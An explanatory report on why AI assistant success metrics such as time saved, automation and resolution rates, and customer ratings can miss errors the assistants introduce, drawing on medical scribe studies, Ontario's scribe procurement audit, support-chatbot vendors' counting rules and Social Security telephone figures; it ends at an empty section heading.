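# Why an AI assistant's success metrics can miss the errors it introduces

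## What do organisations count when they judge an AI assistant a success?

An AI assistant uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to draft, summarise, advise or answer, either for a worker or directly for the public. Hospitals use assistants to write up consultations, online shops use them to handle complaints, and public agencies use them to answer the telephone. Organisations judge whether an assistant works by tracking success metrics such as minutes saved, calls handled and customer ratings. Many of these are efficiency metrics, which count time, volume or cost. Quality metrics measure whether the output was correct and complete, or whether people got the help they needed. An assistant can halve the time it takes to write a note and still get the note wrong, and an organisation that tracks only efficiency may not find out.

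### What the assistant does

Clinicians call their version of an AI assistant an ambient scribe. It records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it, and condenses the transcript into a note, often to a template. Many products then attach clinical codes (standard labels for diagnoses and treatments that other computer systems can read), draft a referral letter and fill in the patient's record. NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, tells health organisations in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* to make sure that users review and approve each output before anything further happens with it. It also warns that the software may struggle with rapid speech or clinical abbreviations, or may record something a patient said hypothetically as a confirmed diagnosis.

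In customer support, the assistant often works behind a human employee. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied such a system at Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer with a refund or delivery problem first talks to a chatbot, which offers solutions from a fixed list. If that fails, a support worker can take over the chat. The assistant then drafts a diagnosis and a proposed solution for the worker, who is often handling several chats at once and can adopt, change or ignore the draft.

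Other systems answer the public directly, with no employee reviewing the answer first. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has put a conversational chatbot on its national telephone line. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the chatbot responds to 74 frequently asked questions, so it is a much narrower tool than a scribe.

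### Errors and the people they reach

An error is anything the output gets wrong or leaves out, compared with the source the assistant had to work from. That source is the consultation for a medical note and the agency's rules for a telephone answer.

Two sorts of error recur throughout the research. A fabrication, which many authors call a hallucination, is content that nothing in the source supports. An omission is information in the source that the output should have recorded but did not. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors look for both in notes that the researchers' software had written from consultation transcripts. The doctors found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and found that the notes had left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). There were therefore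 about nine times as many omissions as fabrications. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added together or used alone to work out how much more common omissions were.

Most of these errors would have done little harm. The doctors marked an error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 84 of the 191 fabrications were major. Outside medicine, a serious error can be defined more broadly as one that could change a decision about a person or cause them loss or injury.

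Figures like these come from samples, so researchers usually report them with a 95% confidence interval. If they drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For the fabrication rate of 1.47%, the interval is roughly 1.3% to 1.7%, if we treat each sentence as an independent draw.

An error rate also means little without a baseline, which is the error rate without the assistant. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions, so an AI scribe that makes mistakes may still be an improvement. Many organisations never make this comparison. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed teams that build AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Of the teams with a system in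 use or on trial, only 39% compared it with an alternative such as existing software or human staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

The person harmed by an error is often not the person using the assistant. An affected person is anyone whose life is changed by an output, whether or not they use the system, such as a patient whose allergy is missing from the record or a claimant who is told the wrong deadline. Schwartz and Waters (2026) make the general point in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that AI systems affect people who never use them directly. These non-users do not appear in the assistant's logs, and a survey of its users will not reach them.

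### The families of measures

There is no standard list of success measures. Schwartz and Waters propose six families, from system usage to long-term effects on society. The table below uses seven, which are closer to what organisations report. Its entries on cost and delay are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Family | What it counts | Where the data come from | Cost to collect | When it arrives |
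|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Logins, active users, share of visits or chats with the assistant on | The assistant's own logs | Almost nothing | Same day |
| Time | Minutes per note, chat or call; time on hold | System logs or staff surveys | Low | Days for logs, weeks for surveys |
| Volume and cost | Calls handled, cost per contact | Telephone or chat platform, accounts | Low | Daily to monthly |
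| Automation rate | Share of conversations closed without a human operator | Telephone or chat platform | Almost nothing | Same day |
| Satisfaction | Ratings and survey answers | Customers, patients and staff who choose to respond | Low | Minutes to weeks |
| Checked quality | Errors per output; whether the problem came back | Reviewers with the source in front of them; records of repeat contact | High for review, low for repeat contact | Days to months |
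| Outcomes for affected people | Wrong treatment, lost money, benefits not paid | Complaints, appeals, incident reports, follow-up studies | Highest | Months or years, if at all |

Usage is the easiest measure to collect and the one least related to quality. Logs can show how many people opened the assistant on a given day, but Schwartz and Waters observe that logs rarely show how people fit the tool into a task, when they give up on it, or whether it affects quality or safety.

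Time saved is an obvious benefit to publicise. When NHS England (2026) launched a register of scribe suppliers in January, it said scribes could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. The size of the saving can depend on how it is measured. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at a single medical group. Data from the record system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most clinicians in the survey reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The comparison is not exact because the log analysis covered only the heavier users and the survey included everyone, but if anything that should have made the saving in the logs look bigger.

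Definitions matter as much as data sources. The SSA's published waiting time, the "average speed of answer", was about 7 minutes in September 2025. Callers who stayed on the line that month waited 19 minutes on average, and those who accepted a callback waited about an hour for it. The agency counts an accepted callback as a wait of zero, which pulls the average down. The inspector general's auditors recalculated the published figures and found them accurate, even though they don't reflect how long callers waited.

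According to the same audit, the SSA served 68 million callers in the 2025 fiscal year, 65% more than the year before. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000, though for part of the year, until April 2025, the agency counted automated responses instead of calls, so one call could count more than once. These numbers imply an automation rate of about half of all callers served. Another 25 million calls ended without service because the caller hung up or missed the callback, or the agency never called back or had no free line. Including those calls lowers the rate to about 37%. Under either calculation, a call that the chatbot answers wrongly raises the automation rate as much as one it answers correctly.

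Satisfaction scores have the advantage of coming from people, but only from those who are asked and choose to respond. Taobao invites customers to rate each chat from one to five. The SSA offers a survey after calls, and on average 87% of respondents in 2025 said the agency had resolved their issue at the first contact. Callers who dealt only with the automated service never receive that survey, though the agency does collect comments on its website. The 87% therefore leaves out the roughly half of people served who spoke to no employee.

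*Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Qian and colleagues, 2024) examines early feedback on an assistant that Adobe was building for its business customers. About 76% of interactions drew no feedback, even though every user could give it, and about 30% of the feedback came from one user. An early version of the assistant had an error rate above 50%, but in surveys and feedback sessions customers did not seem to perceive a rate that high. Users who cannot see a mistake have no reason to mark the answer down for it. When the team later ranked errors by severity, it put the answer that "looks right, but is wrong" at the top.

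Checking quality means comparing the output with the source, which takes a lot of work. To check 450 notes, Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors, assigned two reviewers to every note, and had a senior clinician settle disagreements. Using a scoring form such as the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which rates a note on nine aspects including thoroughness and internal consistency, takes less work but still requires a qualified person's time. NHS England asks organisations that adopt scribes to audit their clinical documentation continuously and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

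Some of what organisations call human checking produces no measure of quality. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents relied on people to validate outputs, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside human review. The 74% includes end users who approve outputs as they work. Their corrections may well improve the output, but unless someone records them, the organisation won't know how often the assistant was wrong.

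Repeat contact, when a customer returns with the same problem within a set number of days, is an easier quality measure to collect because the data are already in the company's records. Ni and colleagues used a three-day window and kept the result separate from chat speed and customer ratings. The measure counts only problems that customers noticed and thought worth raising again.

Most organisations would say they ultimately care about outcomes for the people affected, but outcomes are the hardest thing to measure. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, separate outputs, such as minutes saved, from outcomes, meaning what those minutes make possible, such as safer care or staff who stay in the job. They find that most evaluations of scribes measure only the minutes saved. Outcomes are hard to measure partly because they appear late. Pan and colleagues describe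 an insurance system whose builders learn how well it performs only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. By then other things may also have gone wrong, so it takes some work to establish whether the assistant caused the problem.

Published evaluations of AI scribes mostly rely on measures that are easy to collect. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six prominent evaluations and classed five as having systematically measured both efficiency and clinician satisfaction, mostly from record-system logs and clinician surveys. None of the six made a structured comparison of AI-written and human-written notes. Ekstrom chose the six by hand and worked alone, and hospitals may have made such checks without publishing them. But *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review that screened 1,450 studies and kept six,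 similarly found a consistent reduction in documentation time and little attention to transcription errors or fabricated content.

### An example with round numbers

Later sections return to this invented example. A company runs a support assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in 1 of every 5,000, or ten a month. For example, it might tell a customer that they have sixty days to return a faulty appliance when they have thirty, and the customer loses the refund. Staff check 2% of conversations for quality, or 1,000 a month. A later section covers how many of the ten errors this sample is likely to include. The company also tracks usage, handling time, cost per conversation, the automation rate and the average customer rating.

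Then the supplier updates the model, and serious errors rise from ten to twenty, or from 0.02% of conversations to 0.04%. Twice as many customers now lose money or something else that matters to them. Which of the company's measures would change?

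## Who chooses the measures, and what decides the choice?

The company in the example tracks five figures and checks one conversation in fifty, and someone probably chose those measures before the assistant answered its first customer. The people who choose are often those who bought the assistant, and their reason for buying it shapes what they count. In public services, that reason is often a shortage of staff or money. For example, the UK's Ministry of Justice gave probation officers a transcription tool to raise productivity, according to the National Audit Office's October 2026 case study, *Productivity improvement*. An organisation that buys a tool to save hours will first want to know how many hours it has saved.

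### The business case and the data at hand

Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described one such purchase in a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Before buying anything, the council surveyed how its children's social workers spent their time. They were working nine hours a week beyond their paid hours and spending about a third of their time on administration. The council could not afford more administrators, so Morgan tried Magic Notes, which records a conversation and drafts the record. The pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average, and the council plans to repeat the survey after a year of full use.

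Morgan also said that case records had become more detailed and accurate. Staff must edit every note, and line managers also check the notes' quality. But the figures in the talk were about time. The council had a baseline for time because overwork was the problem it set out to solve, and Morgan described no baseline for the accuracy of records.

Organisations have a stronger incentive to measure efficiency when their budgets already depend on the savings. Worcestershire County Council is cutting 22 social care roles, and *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that an AI tool could help to replace them. A council in that position will quickly learn whether the remaining staff can keep up with the work. It will probably take longer to learn that records have got worse, and a manager who reports the problem is also reporting that the savings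 were smaller than planned.

Governments also publicise time savings. When ministers launched national guidance on AI in social care in November 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reported that a pilot in Swindon had cut administrative time by 63%. Writing up an assessment of someone's care needs took an hour and a half instead of four hours, and the assessment conversation took 30 minutes instead of 90. The shorter conversation is harder to interpret than the shorter write-up, because the hour saved could mean less note-taking or fewer questions, and a time measure records the same gain either way. The department also praised an assistant in Peterborough that had answered over 1,200 staff questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or roughly 300 hours in total, but the announcement didn't include how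 many of the answers were right.

Organisations also favour data that their systems already record. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the responsible ministry tracked the number of people using Microsoft Copilot Chat, the one approved chatbot, as a performance indicator. The auditor criticised the ministry for setting no target and recommended one, because provincial staff were mostly using less secure alternatives. A usage target makes sense for moving staff to the approved chatbot, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot's answers are any good.

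Some evaluations include quality, but in a form that is easy to collect. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, found that staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. It also found an improvement in "perceived work quality", but that measure, like customer ratings, leaves out the errors that users miss.

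### What councils evaluated

For its project *Transcribing trust*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, asked councils why they were adopting AI transcription tools in social care and what their metrics of success were. The findings, published in February 2026, drew on 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*. Most of the interviews were with social workers, but the researchers also spoke to the senior managers who buy and evaluate the tools and to experts from industry and universities.

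Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that councils tended to run their own evaluations and to focus more on efficiency savings than on the quality of care records. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Bruff explained that councils had often bought the tools to cope with scarce resources, so they had to show a tangible saving, and that many lacked the staff to do more even when they wanted to. Some councils with more capacity ran detailed evaluations on several measures and asked people who had grown up in care how they felt about the tools.

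In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), the institute's associate director for public services, adds that tight resources encouraged short, light pilots and sometimes a pared-down purchasing process. Some suppliers commit to designing a pilot and evaluation jointly with every council that uses their tool. This gets evaluations done that might not happen otherwise, but it also gives the supplier a say in what counts as success. Government can also help choose the measures for a tool it built. In a pilot of Minute, a transcription tool that central government built, 22 councils filled in a questionnaire. According to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, the association wrote the questions with the local government ministry and i.AI, the government's AI unit.

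Interviews at 17 councils help explain why nobody can say how common errors are, though they cannot show what share of all councils neglect quality. Social workers told the researchers about serious errors, including a record of suicidal thoughts that the person had never mentioned, but Bruff said it was difficult to tell how often they occurred across the care system. Parker notes that councils also lack detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. The missing evidence could favour the tools. Parker thinks it possible that, used responsibly, they produce records as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own.

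A pilot that times only the drafting will overstate the time saved by careful staff. Some social workers checked a draft in about two minutes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Parker argues that any cost-benefit analysis should include the time that safe use requires. In separate work on productivity claims, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends building measurement into deployments from the start, including measures of error rates and service quality, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*.

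### How Ontario chose its medical scribes

Ontario tested the accuracy of AI scribes before approving them for its doctors, but it gave the results little weight. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the process in consultation with the health ministry, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. It approved 20 vendors, and doctors could buy from that list or use something else.

Vendors first declared that their systems met requirements such as having security controls and generating comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then gave the systems that passed a score out of 530. The table uses the Auditor General of Ontario's figures and combines the separate security items into one row.

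| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Security controls and reports | 93 | 55 | 59% |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 | 91% |
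| Business, including training and price | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Presence in Ontario, which covered things like local partnerships, ownership and the location of headquarters, was worth 30% of the score, or 159 of 530 points. The accuracy of the notes was worth 4%. Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion. The average approved vendor scored 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, and would have passed without those 12. A vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else.

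The 4% slightly understates the attention to accuracy, because the clinical format criterion also covered whether vendors monitored and improved the accuracy of their notes over time. But only the 20-point test checked the notes directly.

For that test, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Vendors ran the recordings through their systems offline, returned the notes and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Supply Ontario did not ask for a live demonstration, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Medical professionals then assessed the notes.

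All 20 approved systems made errors. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody in the recording had mentioned, or the statement "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.

The Auditor General of Ontario gives two figures for missing detail. Seventeen of the 20 systems left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and 6 of those 17 did so in both. The other 11 did so in only one, so 23 of the 40 notes lacked key details. The audit's chart of error types shows the 6, while much of the press coverage, including Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), reported the 17.

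None of these numbers is an error rate for ordinary consultations. Two notes per system are too few to estimate one. A scribe that fabricated something in one in ten notes would still have an 81% chance of producing two notes without fabrications. Every system also worked from the same two recordings, so a single unclear drug name could account for many of the 12 medication errors. The test could show that errors were common among the systems on offer, but not which system was safest.

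Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements from the first stage should also count and that the combined weight was appropriate. That is reasonable for some requirements, but a vendor's declaration that its notes are comprehensive is weak evidence that they are. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two Ontario doctors who use scribes saw the reliance on vendors' unverified statements as the audit's most significant finding. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, but its reply gave only security and privacy as reasons.

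Others objected that the tests, done in 2024, were old. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, said it was "not news" that scribes of that period hallucinated. Henry Li, an emergency doctor, said in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) that earlier models were much less accurate than current ones. The age of the tests is a good reason not to treat the counts as a description of today's scribes, but it does not answer the criticism of the scoring, because Supply Ontario chose the weights when those older systems were on offer.

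Doctors also pointed out that they are expected to review every note and remain responsible for its accuracy. OntarioMD's guidelines instruct them to do this review. But the systems did not have to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note, so the province had no record of how often doctors checked. A later section discusses whether such review catches the errors.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, said that doctors would always review the notes and that the errors had occurred only in testing, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. He also said doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week on average. OntarioMD had earlier reported that scribes cut paperwork time by 70% to 90%, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Those savings may be real, but they don't refute a finding about accuracy.

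### Why rewarding one measure can weaken another

A set of measures that leaves out quality can also change how people work. Holmström and Milgrom argued in 1991 that when a job includes several tasks and the employer rewards only the one it can measure, workers put less effort into the others.

Suppose the manager of the support assistant in the running example has 100 staff hours a month to divide between getting the assistant to close more conversations without a person and checking its answers. The company pays the manager a bonus based on the automation rate, which works out at £5 for each hour spent on closing more conversations, and pays nothing for avoiding errors. The manager still cares about giving customers the right answer, and values each hour of checking at £3. The manager therefore puts all 100 hours into closing conversations. If the company cut the bonus to £2 an hour, the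 manager would put all 100 into checking. In practice, each extra hour on either job achieves a little less than the one before, so the hours would shift gradually. But a larger bonus for automation would still reduce checking, even though the company never asked for less.

The scoring in Ontario gave vendors a similar incentive. A bidder with limited time could gain up to 159 points from its presence in the province but only 20 from better notes. The approved vendors averaged 86% of the available points for local presence and 60% for their notes. This is consistent with vendors responding to the incentive but doesn't prove it, because a local partnership may be easier to arrange than an accurate scribe.

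The argument assumes that the two jobs compete for the same hours. An assistant that saves more time than checking takes can ease that competition, because staff can spend some of the saved time on closer review. The argument also assumes that the person dividing the hours has something to gain from the measured task. Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that the tool in Dumfries and Galloway was never meant to cut costs, and that social workers there would not get more cases because of it. Most social workers in the Ada Lovelace study said they decided how to use the time they saved. When no target is attached to that time, staff have less reason to rush the checking.

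That could change. One team leader told the researchers that services might later introduce targets, and Parker gives larger caseloads and quicker appointments as examples. Under the multitask argument, such targets would push staff to check less, even if the tool stayed the same. An employer can respond by also measuring quality, which costs money, or by rewarding speed less.

### What the rules require after deployment

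Rules can make an organisation measure something that its business case leaves out. NHS England's guidance on scribes does this fairly directly, through the continuous audits and independent monitoring described earlier. The Auditor General of Ontario, looking for practices that the province could copy, also notes that under the guidance, issued in April 2025, NHS bodies should use only systems registered with the UK medicines and devices regulator as Class I medical devices. Of these requirements, the continuous audit is the one that could reveal a change in accuracy after an update.

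Social care has had looser rules, even though social workers use similar tools to write records that can affect decisions in court. Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that the scribes social workers use are not necessarily approved for clinical settings. Some councils in the study had banned the tools for statutory work (duties imposed by law), while others were keen to use them for it. Some police forces had banned the tools from meetings with social workers and children because of doubts about accuracy.

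The national guidance of November 2026 is meant to reduce this variation. The Department of Health and Social Care describes it as a single reference point for children's and adult social care, with principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The department says it supports councils' own decisions about adopting AI, so much will still depend on what each council chooses to measure.

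In Ontario, a law in force since January 2025 allows the government to regulate how public bodies use AI, including the steps they must take to manage risk. For its own AI projects, the government has a process that runs from a first risk assessment to approval by a senior committee. The Auditor General found that the ministry had not yet decided who should track a project after approval, or when and how.

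Separate contracts cover the scribes. Supply Ontario says all current contracts require an annual outside report on the vendor's data controls, which can show whether patient information is secure but not whether the notes are accurate. It has also agreed to look into whether future systems could require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. None of the auditor's ten recommendations explicitly calls for repeating the accuracy test on the 20 approved systems. Repeating it would be the most direct way to find out whether newer versions have improved as much as their defenders believe.

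## How can errors leave every success figure unchanged?

If serious errors at the company in the running example double from ten a month to twenty, usage, handling time, cost per conversation and automation rate will probably not change. The average customer rating may fall, but by too little for anyone to notice. Efficiency metrics measure how long a conversation took and how it ended, and both can be the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

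The table traces one of these errors, in which the assistant tells a customer that they have sixty days to return a faulty appliance when they have thirty.

| Day | What happens to the customer | What the company's figures show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about returns, reads "sixty days" and types "ok thanks" | One more conversation closed without a person |
| 1 | Ignores the survey, or gives five stars | No rating, or a five |
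| 4 | Has no reason to get in touch again | No repeat contact within three days |
| 45 | Sends the appliance back, and the warehouse refuses the refund | Nothing, and the report covering day 1 is already out |
| 46 | Phones to argue | One new call about returns |

The call on day 46 is the only trace of the error, and nothing links it to the chat on day 1. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a similar case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable.

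### Why companies don't hear from the customer

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they have trouble spotting a wrong one. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used an AI model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model flagged some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% of the failures were plainly visible. One common pattern was a confident wrong answer that the user accepted.

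The 79% figure is probably too high for customer service. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. "Failure" included both factual errors and answers that misjudged what the user wanted.

When Potts and Sudhof gave a sample of the old questions to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the people who had asked the questions never saw the new answers, so this part of the study can't show how they would have reacted.

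Customers who do notice a problem may leave without reporting it. Support centres had trouble interpreting silence before they had AI assistants. In *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied chat services staffed by people, where customers can type a question while they queue. If a customer never writes again, the company can't tell from the timestamps whether they gave up waiting or read the reply and left without saying thanks. Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations were ambiguous in this way, ranging from 3% to 70%.

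Castellanos and colleagues trained a model to sort the ambiguous conversations at one US telecommunications company by their text. It classed about 52% as conversations where the customer had given up and the rest as ones where the customer had received help. As far as the researchers know, every company counts all such customers as served. Those who gave up did so because of the queue, so the 52% figure doesn't apply to AI assistants, but it is a reason not to treat silence as satisfaction.

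Surveys reach only some of the people who would otherwise stay silent. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) reports that customers rated 5.55% of 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform. Of the 3,911 ratings, 2,755 were fives and 355 were three or lower. Nobody knows whether customers in the other 94% of conversations were equally happy.

Potteiger's company, which sells software for analysing customer text, tried to fill that gap by having a language model estimate satisfaction from each transcript. The estimates matched customers' ratings better than a standard analysis of tone did, but the model caught only 31% of the low-rated conversations. Some dissatisfaction never appears in the text. One customer, for example, thanked the support agent and then gave a rating of 1. A customer who believes a wrong answer isn't dissatisfied yet, so the model has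 no dissatisfaction to detect.

A customer who comes back may also use a different channel. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, counts one person's visits through several channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. If someone gets a bad answer by chat and then phones, a company that counts contacts will record one problem as two pieces of work. Measuring repeat contact can partly fix this, and a later section covers experiments that did so.

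### When silence counts as success

Some suppliers count a customer's silence as success. Intercom sells an AI assistant called Fin and charges $0.99 for each "resolution". A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that Fin's last answer was satisfactory, for example by typing "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

Intercom states on its pricing page that if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves, it counts this as an assumed resolution and charges for it. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. It also cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

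None of these limits would catch the error in the table. The customer typed "ok thanks", so the wrong answer counts as a confirmed resolution, and the phone call on day 46 does not count as a return to the same conversation.

For its standard messaging assistant, Zendesk counts an automated resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation finds the reply relevant. In its advanced product, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the assistant satisfied the request. These checks should exclude many replies that miss the point of the question. They are less likely to exclude a wrong return period, because "sixty days" is a relevant and complete reply to a question about returns. To detect the error, the model would need the company's policy as well as the conversation.

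The silence that counts as success can also come from the business's own staff. In the replies to James's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024), a feedback thread on Zendesk's website, one business described testing an older feature that answers emails with suggested help articles. Zendesk counted a request as resolved if the customer opened an article and nobody wrote anything more for 72 hours. In busy periods, the business's staff could take longer than that to reply, so a request still waiting for a person could count as resolved automatically. The business checked about 100 requests and found that roughly 30% had not been resolved automatically. This is one business's small test, and Zendesk's staff replied that they would review the rule.

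A supplier can also change which conversations count as successes. Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate included only "verified" resolutions, those with additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate now also includes "contained" resolutions, in which the assistant handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. If 300 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 200 are contained, the old rate is 30% and the new one is 50% for the same service.

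Zendesk warned its customers that the rate might rise. It shows the two kinds of resolution separately, bills only for the verified ones and has applied the new definitions to up to two years of past data. The dashboard therefore shows a consistent trend, but a manager who compares it with last year's printed report may mistake the change in definitions for an improvement.

A resolution rate can depend heavily on how silent exits are counted. Jovanović's *The AI resolution rate gap* examines 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn's AI support agent between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 13,299 of them (45.9%) without a person and passed 1,662 to staff. In the other 14,042, the visitor left without either happening. Counting all of these silent exits as resolved raises the rate to 94.3%.

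Outlearn competes with the suppliers whose figures Jovanović criticises, so it benefits if readers distrust high resolution rates. The 94.3% is also an upper limit, because some of the silent visitors may have left before getting an answer, and Intercom's rule would exclude them. Outlearn's stricter rule, which gives 45.9%, requires only that its agent closed the conversation, so that figure doesn't measure how many customers got correct help. Some of the 13,299 may have received wrong answers, and many of the silent visitors may have found what they needed.

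Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve suppliers in September 2026. Ten published a resolution figure, but only three of those explained what they counted as a resolution. A buyer comparing the other seven figures cannot tell whether a higher one comes from a better assistant or a looser definition.

### Changing the denominator

In the summer of 2026, Intercom changed the denominator of its resolution rate. It had been dividing the number of conversations Fin resolved by the number in which Fin was active, including those Fin never had a chance to answer, for instance because the business had told it to send certain topics straight to staff. The new denominator leaves those out.

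Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example of a month with 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750, had the opportunity to answer 500 and resolved 250.

| Measure | Old calculation | New calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

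The change makes sense for a business that wants to know how well Fin answers questions, because it excludes questions Fin was not allowed to answer. Intercom explained the change publicly, let customers switch between the old and new versions for about a month, and left the automation rate alone. But a resolution rate that rises from 33% to 50% looks like a large improvement to anyone who missed the announcement.

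A business can now also raise its resolution rate by narrowing what Fin may answer. Suppose the company in Sher's example sends 100 more conversations to staff, all of which Fin would have failed to resolve. The resolution rate becomes 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. This may be a good decision, since staff will handle the difficult questions, but Fin's remaining answers are no better than before.

None of the three rates depends on whether the answers were right. If 5 of the 250 resolved conversations contained a wrong answer that the customer believed, every figure in the table would be the same. If Fin had avoided those errors by detecting its uncertainty and passing the five customers to a person, the automation rate would have fallen slightly, to 24.5%, and the new resolution rate to 49%.

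### People the figures leave out

Some measures leave out whole groups of people. The Social Security telephone figures described earlier were accurate, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General also found that service had improved during the 2025 fiscal year, with the average speed of answer falling from a peak of 30 minutes in January to 7 minutes in September. But the figures provide little information about several groups of callers.

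The largest group the post-call survey misses is people who spoke only to a machine. The agency counts them as served if they use the automated system and don't go on to speak to an employee, which is close to a telephone version of an assumed resolution. The agency routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls, which could reveal wrong answers, but the audit gives no error rate from those reviews.

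Counting accepted callbacks as waits of zero greatly lowers the average wait. Over the 2025 fiscal year, employees answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and called back 23.8 million others. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* says those who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes on average. If the callbacks count as zero, the average for all 33.1 million callers is about 17 minutes, close to the official 15.9. If they count at their true average of 109 minutes, it is about 95 minutes. The agency has a reason to separate the two groups, because waiting for a callback is less of a burden than staying on hold, but zero is not a good estimate of either group's wait.

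The waiting-time averages also omit the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service, including callbacks the agency cancelled because it had not made them by the end of the day. A caller who waits an hour and gets help therefore raises the average, while one who gives up after half an hour has no effect on it.

The agency also removed most of the telephone measures from its public website in July 2025, including the average wait for a callback. Nextgov reported that the commissioner told lawmakers this was to avoid discouraging people from calling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for the audit, accused the agency of covering up long waits, while the agency pointed to the auditors' finding that its figures were accurate.

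Part of the improvement came from moving field-office employees to the phones, which could cause problems that the telephone figures don't measure. In July, the agency began assigning about 1,000 of these employees a day to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in one month. They do no field-office work on the days they answer calls. The agency said it had found no major problems in the field offices so far, but the auditors did not check.

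### How an average hides a few people

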